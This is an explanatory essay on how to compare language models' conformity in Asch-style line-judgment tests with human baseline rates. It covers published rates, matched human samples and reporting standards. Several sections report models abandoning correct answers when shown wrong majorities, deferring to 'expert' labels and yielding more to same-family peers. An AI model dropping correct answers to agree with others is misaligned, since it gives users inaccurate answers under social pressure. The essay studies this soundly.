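Bose's zero rates also need careful interpretation. One reply that Bose quotes refers to a line of 15 units, so the prompt seems to have given the lengths as numbers. Matching two numbers is easier than counting equals signs, as models had to do in the study by Soffer and colleagues. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever yielded in Bose's study, while several models of that size yielded on more than 32% of the line trials in Soffer's. Soffer's prompt did not name Asch, but it described "a visual perception study about line length judgment" and then listed seven participants who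 agreed on a wrong line. A model might recognize the experiment from those cues alone, but Bose did not test this.

Researchers can do much to address a model's familiarity with Asch's experiment. They can leave out the experiment's name, replace the lines with unfamiliar material, and compare yielding rates between named and unnamed versions. However, they cannot discard suspicious participants as Asch did, because all samples from a model share the same training.

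## Choosing and reporting a human comparison rate

If a model yields on 13% of trials, researchers usually show whether that is high or low by comparing it with a human rate. Most use one of Asch's figures, but several others are available, and for some purposes no human rate is needed.

### What the comparison is for

To assess whether models resemble people, researchers need a human comparison group that did nearly the same task. Otherwise, a difference in rates may come from the task. They also need more than one number, because a model can conform as often as people do but under different conditions. For example, a single correct ally removed most of the group's influence on Asch's participants but had little effect on the models that Soffer and colleagues tested.

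When the aim is instead to predict how a model will behave in a group, a human rate helps only if the model stands in for people, as in a simulation of voters. To predict how a model will act among other models, researchers should test it with the labels, wording and number of peers it will encounter in use, since a few words about the peers can greatly change its conformity rate.

Others want to judge whether a model is reliable enough for a job. Suppose a bank adds a model to a panel that reviews loan applications. The bank needs to know how often the model will drop a correct objection when the other reviewers disagree, and what each error costs. A human rate matters only if the alternative is a human reviewer, and then the relevant rate is that of loan officers, not students judging lines.

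### The published rates

Asch's 37% is the most fully documented rate. His monograph gives the errors on every trial and the number of people with each score, so a researcher can recalculate the rate under a different scoring rule. Counting only exact repetitions of the majority's error, for example, gives 33%. The 37% figure suits a test that copies his procedure and scoring, but it is probably too high as a rate for people in general, because most later replications found less conformity. The 32% that Soffer and colleagues use is probably too high for the same reason, and it comes from a smaller sample.

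The pooled 29% covers 4,627 people instead of 123, so no single laboratory affects it much. But it mixes so many versions of the procedure that it doesn't correspond to any particular experiment that researchers could repeat with a model.

The 25% rate from the closest copies of Asch's procedure avoids most of that mixing, but this helps only if the model test follows Asch just as closely. Those experiments count as close copies because they used his lines and live confederates, and a text prompt has neither.

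The Swiss 33% is the best of the four rates for a statement about people today. It is recent, the sample includes women, and the public data let researchers calculate the same statistic they used for the model. But Franzen and Mader had no control group and tested students at one university. When they paid for correct answers, the rate was 25%. A model receives no payment, but its developers have trained it to answer correctly, so neither condition is obviously the closer match, and it is better to quote both rates.

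These four figures differ by at most 12 points, and nearly all the participants knew that the others could hear or see their answers. Keeping answers private can change the rate by more than that. When Asch had participants write their answers, the error rate fell from 37% to 12.5%.

### A range, a new sample or no human rate

Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but Bond and Smith's full range of 0% to 60% is so wide that almost any model would fall inside it. The estimated variation between experiments gives a narrower range. About 95% of the true effects should lie between a *d* of 0.3 and 1.5. At 27 to 32 percentage points per unit of *d*, these limits convert to 8% to 10% and 41% to 48%, so a new line experiment should have a true rate between about 10% and 45%. The range is rough because the conversion is inaccurate for large effects. Experiments with private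 answers would match a text prompt better, but there are too few of them to use alone.

Researchers can also avoid relying on published rates in two ways. They can give a new sample of people the same items in the same format as the model, which is the best option for describing how closely the model resembles people, but also the most expensive. Or they can compare the model with how it answers alone, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou do. This is cheap and suits judgments of reliability, but it cannot show whether the model is like a person.

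### A 13% model and a 41% model

The table compares these candidates with two rates from Soffer and colleagues: the 13% average for their 12 models, and the 41% for Llama-3.2-3B, the highest of the 12. Both model rates are treated as exact. The table also includes three human conditions that differ from the usual procedure, and gives 95% margins of error where they can be calculated from the published results.

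| Human comparison rate | Model at 13% | Model at 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Asch's main experiment, 37% (31–43%) | Lower | No clear difference |
| Bern, unpaid, 33% (28–38%) | Lower | Higher |
| All line experiments, 29% | Lower | Higher |
| Closest copies of Asch, 25% | Lower | Higher |
| Expected range for a new line experiment, 10–45% | Inside | Inside |
| Asch, written answers, 12.5% | About the same | Higher |
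| Deutsch and Gerard, own answer written first, 8% | Higher | Higher |
| Abrams and colleagues, in-group majority, aloud, 58% | Lower | Lower |
| None: the model's own correct answers when alone | Loses 13 in 100 | Loses 41 in 100 |

The 13% model is less conformist than people by all four published averages, but not when compared with people who wrote their answers, although those experiments were small. This exception matters because nobody hears a model's answer, which arguably makes Asch's written condition his closest to a model test. The 41% model is more conformist than people by three of the averages. The comparison with Asch's own sample is uncertain, and people facing a majority from their own group conformed more than the model did. Neither "less conformist than people" nor "more conformist than people" holds across the full range of human rates. A matched human sample could support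 or overturn either claim, but Soffer and colleagues did not test people.

The 41% is also an average of very different rates on the line task and the other eight tasks. On those eight, Llama-3.2-3B yielded on 33.4% of trials, almost exactly the Swiss rate. So the model yielded about as often on exam questions and logic puzzles, for which Asch has no human figure, as people do on lines. If all nine tasks count equally in its 40.8% average, its rate on the line task must have been 9 × 40.8 − 8 × 33.4, or about 100%, though many of the correct answers it abandoned there were probably lucky guesses.

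### Mixing answers with people

The conclusions change again if a writer compares a model's share of answers with a share of people, such as the 76% of Asch's participants who erred at least once. The comparable figure for a model is its chance of yielding at least once in 12 independent trials. That chance is 82% for a model that yields on 13% of trials and over 99% for one that yields on 41%.

| Model statistic | Human statistic | Model at 13% | Model at 41% |
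|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | Share of answers, 37% | About a third of the human rate | Slightly higher |
| Share of answers | Erred at least once, 76% | About a sixth | About half |
| Yielded at least once | Share of answers, 37% | More than double | Almost triple |
| Yielded at least once | Erred at least once, 76% | Slightly higher | Higher |

Only the first row is a meaningful comparison. The second and third rows use different statistics for humans and models, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. The fourth row uses the same statistic for both but is still misleading, because repeated samples from one model are not equivalent to responses from 123 different people.

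### Does any human rate matter?

When judging a model's reliability, a plainly wrong answer counts as wrong however many people would give it. If a model matches a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches, it doesn't help the user that 26% of the answers Asch's participants gave on such trials were also wrong. A developer who advertises that a model yields less often than students under group pressure has chosen an easy standard.

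A model may still be right to yield, because other people's answers can be evidence. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of two-option questions right when alone. On one question, seven peers who are equally accurate and answer independently all disagree with the model. Each peer multiplies the odds in favour of their option by 70/30, and the model's own answer divides them by the same amount. The odds that the peers are right are therefore (70/30)^6, or about 161 to 1. If six of the peers had copied the seventh, the odds would be even.

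A model that followed this sensible rule would yield, and so answer wrongly, on every critical trial with such questions, because researchers make the majority wrong on those trials. To tell good judgment from gullibility, a test also needs trials on which the majority is right and the model's own initial answer is wrong. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) have a model answer alone and then again after six simulated peers have answered, and they separate harmful revisions from beneficial ones. A change that reduces harmful revisions may also reduce beneficial ones. Soffer and colleagues cite the paper as finding that step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also less likely to accept a right one.

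Both rates are needed to work out whether yielding to peers makes a model more accurate overall. For example, a model that gives up 13% of its right answers to wrong peers and accepts 40% of corrections from right ones would gain accuracy if the peers were right in more than about a quarter of their disagreements with it (13/53).

Peers that share a model's training provide weaker evidence, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. A model that took this into account would probably yield less often to peers from its own family than to peers from another. The models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment did not seem to take it into account. They yielded on 16.4% of trials when the prompt described the majority as models from their own family, and on 6.9% when it described them as models from another.

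A model's accuracy when it answers alone also cannot be the standard if a question has no correct answer, as in Bito and colleagues' vote between fruits. Researchers can still compare the model's votes with and without the others' opinions, but they need another reason to call a change too large.

The differences between models and humans also matter in practice. A manager used to human committees might expect one dissenter to protect a panel of models from a shared error, but would often be wrong. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that larger groups had more influence on models, but that the credibility label attached to the group mattered most. Because the models faced no social penalty for disagreeing, Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that models have learned to treat the word "expert" as strong evidence, or to defer when the context calls for it. Someone who expected the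 discomfort of standing alone to be the main risk would overlook the label's influence.

### People and models with the same material

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had seen the same material and found more conformity in the models. The human data came from an existing study of 341 people. Each person rated their belief in a political statement from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings, and could then change their own. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models the statements and ratings that each person had seen, and had the models play that person from a short description of their demographics and personality.

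The gap between the others' average rating and the subject's first rating had a correlation of 0.32 with the change in the subject's rating for people. The correlation averaged 0.47 for the six models that answer directly and 0.37 for the six that reason first. Eleven of the 12 models had a higher correlation than people, eight of them significantly so, and the twelfth model's correlation was near zero.

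This is the opposite of the conclusion about the 13% model, but the two results don't directly conflict. A political statement leaves more room for opinion than the length of a line does, and the correlation measures how consistently ratings moved towards the group, not how often anyone adopted a wrong answer. The correlation also has a statistical weakness. Both quantities it compares subtract the first rating, so if that rating is too high by chance, the others' average and the second rating will both tend to be lower. The correlation is then positive even if the others had no influence. Proma and colleagues set the models to give varied replies, which could make this worse, although each model saw its first rating again before giving the second.

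The material was also less comparable than it appears, because the models' first ratings correlated at no more than 0.31 with those of the people they were playing. The same peers could therefore agree with the person and disagree with the model. The prompt also included an instruction to consider neighbours' opinions. The experiment is still a good reason not to conclude from exam questions that models conform less than people in general.

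*CogBattery* (2026) combines text versions of cognitive tasks with published human results for each condition, so researchers can test each new model on the same material without recruiting a new human sample. In that study, models' stated confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's did, and larger models were not consistently closer to people. Researchers could build a shared set of conformity items in the same way, and should record confidence as well as answers.

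### How to run a matched human sample

Small differences in procedure can reverse a comparison. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a grammar test in which people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a modest amount of context, the models did as well as people or better. Procedures also differ in conformity tests. Asch's participants heard the group give two correct answers before the first wrong one, while most models are shown a wrong majority on the first question.

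A matched experiment could follow these steps:

1. Choose items that people and the model both get right almost every time when alone, across several wordings. Add items on which the majority is right.
2. Show people the same text as the model, including the instructions, the options and the list of other participants' answers. Give both the same practice questions, or none.
3. Assign people at random to see the others' answers or to answer alone. Do not ask the same person first alone and then with the group, because people who have recorded their own answer yield much less. A model can do both, since a new session removes all trace of the first.
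4. Calculate the same statistic for both: the share of answers that repeat the majority's error, minus the share that give the same error when alone. The usual model measure, which starts from each subject's own correct answers, is not available for people who never answered alone.
5. Match the sequence. Either give each person one critical question, as models usually get, or keep a whole series in one conversation for the model.
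6. Ask people afterwards what they thought the study was about, and report the results with and without those who guessed. Check that online participants did not consult a chatbot.
7. Explain the deception to participants when they finish.

Such an experiment is practical to run online. Participants in Bhanot and Williamson's trivia experiment saw something close to what a model receives, and each answered 60 questions.

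The sample size depends on how much people differ. If each person answers several critical questions, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 110 people when scores vary as much as they did in Bern, and about 160 when they vary as much as Asch's. If each person answers only one critical question and a third of them yield, it requires about 340. The group that answers alone is additional to these numbers.

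Detecting a small difference between two human conditions takes a large sample. Franzen and Mader's power analysis, a calculation of the sample needed to detect an effect, suggested about 100 people per condition for a five-point difference. With the spread of scores they then found, detecting that difference would take about 450 per condition. A sample of 100 per condition can reliably detect a difference of at least about 11 points.

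Researchers also have to decide which people to test. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan's argument that most psychological findings come from a narrow population, often called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The Asch literature fits that description. Bond and Smith found no difference between students and other participants in the American experiments, but only 15 of the 133 experiments they analyzed worldwide clearly used people other than students.

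The purpose of the comparison should determine which people to use, such as voters for a simulated election or loan officers for a panel that reviews loans. Choosing people because they resemble the model would bias the comparison towards finding a resemblance. *Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications* (2024), a review, reports that Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that models most resembled WEIRD populations, and resembled other populations less the more those populations differed from WEIRD ones (a correlation of −0.70). The review also lists a 2023 study in which GPT leaned towards an "Eastern holistic" style of thinking. Both results describe models that are now several generations old.

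### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, contains rules that also suit conformity tests. Under these rules, a report should state the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. If the human statistic is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's, the report should justify it. This rule would reveal most comparisons between a share of answers and a share of people. A report with no human baseline should explain why one is inappropriate or impractical and offer another reference point.

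For a conformity test, a complete report would include:

- The purpose of the comparison, and why the chosen human rate suits it
- The exact statistic on each side, and whether it counts wrong answers other than the majority's
- The accuracy of the people and the model when alone, on the same items
- The number of peers, their labels, how wrong they were and whether they were unanimous
- Whether people answered aloud, in writing or in private
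- Results for each item or task as well as the average
- A margin of error that treats each person, not each answer, as the unit, and the number of different models and prompts
- How often the model accepted a correction when the majority was right

A fair summary of the 12 models, using a published human rate, might read:

After seven unanimous wrong answers, the models gave up an average of 13% of the answers they had got right when asked alone. One small model gave up 41%, and no other gave up more than 17%. Swiss students who heard four people give a wrong answer aloud got 33% of line judgments wrong. The tasks, audience and scoring differed, so the gap does not show that models are less conformist than people.
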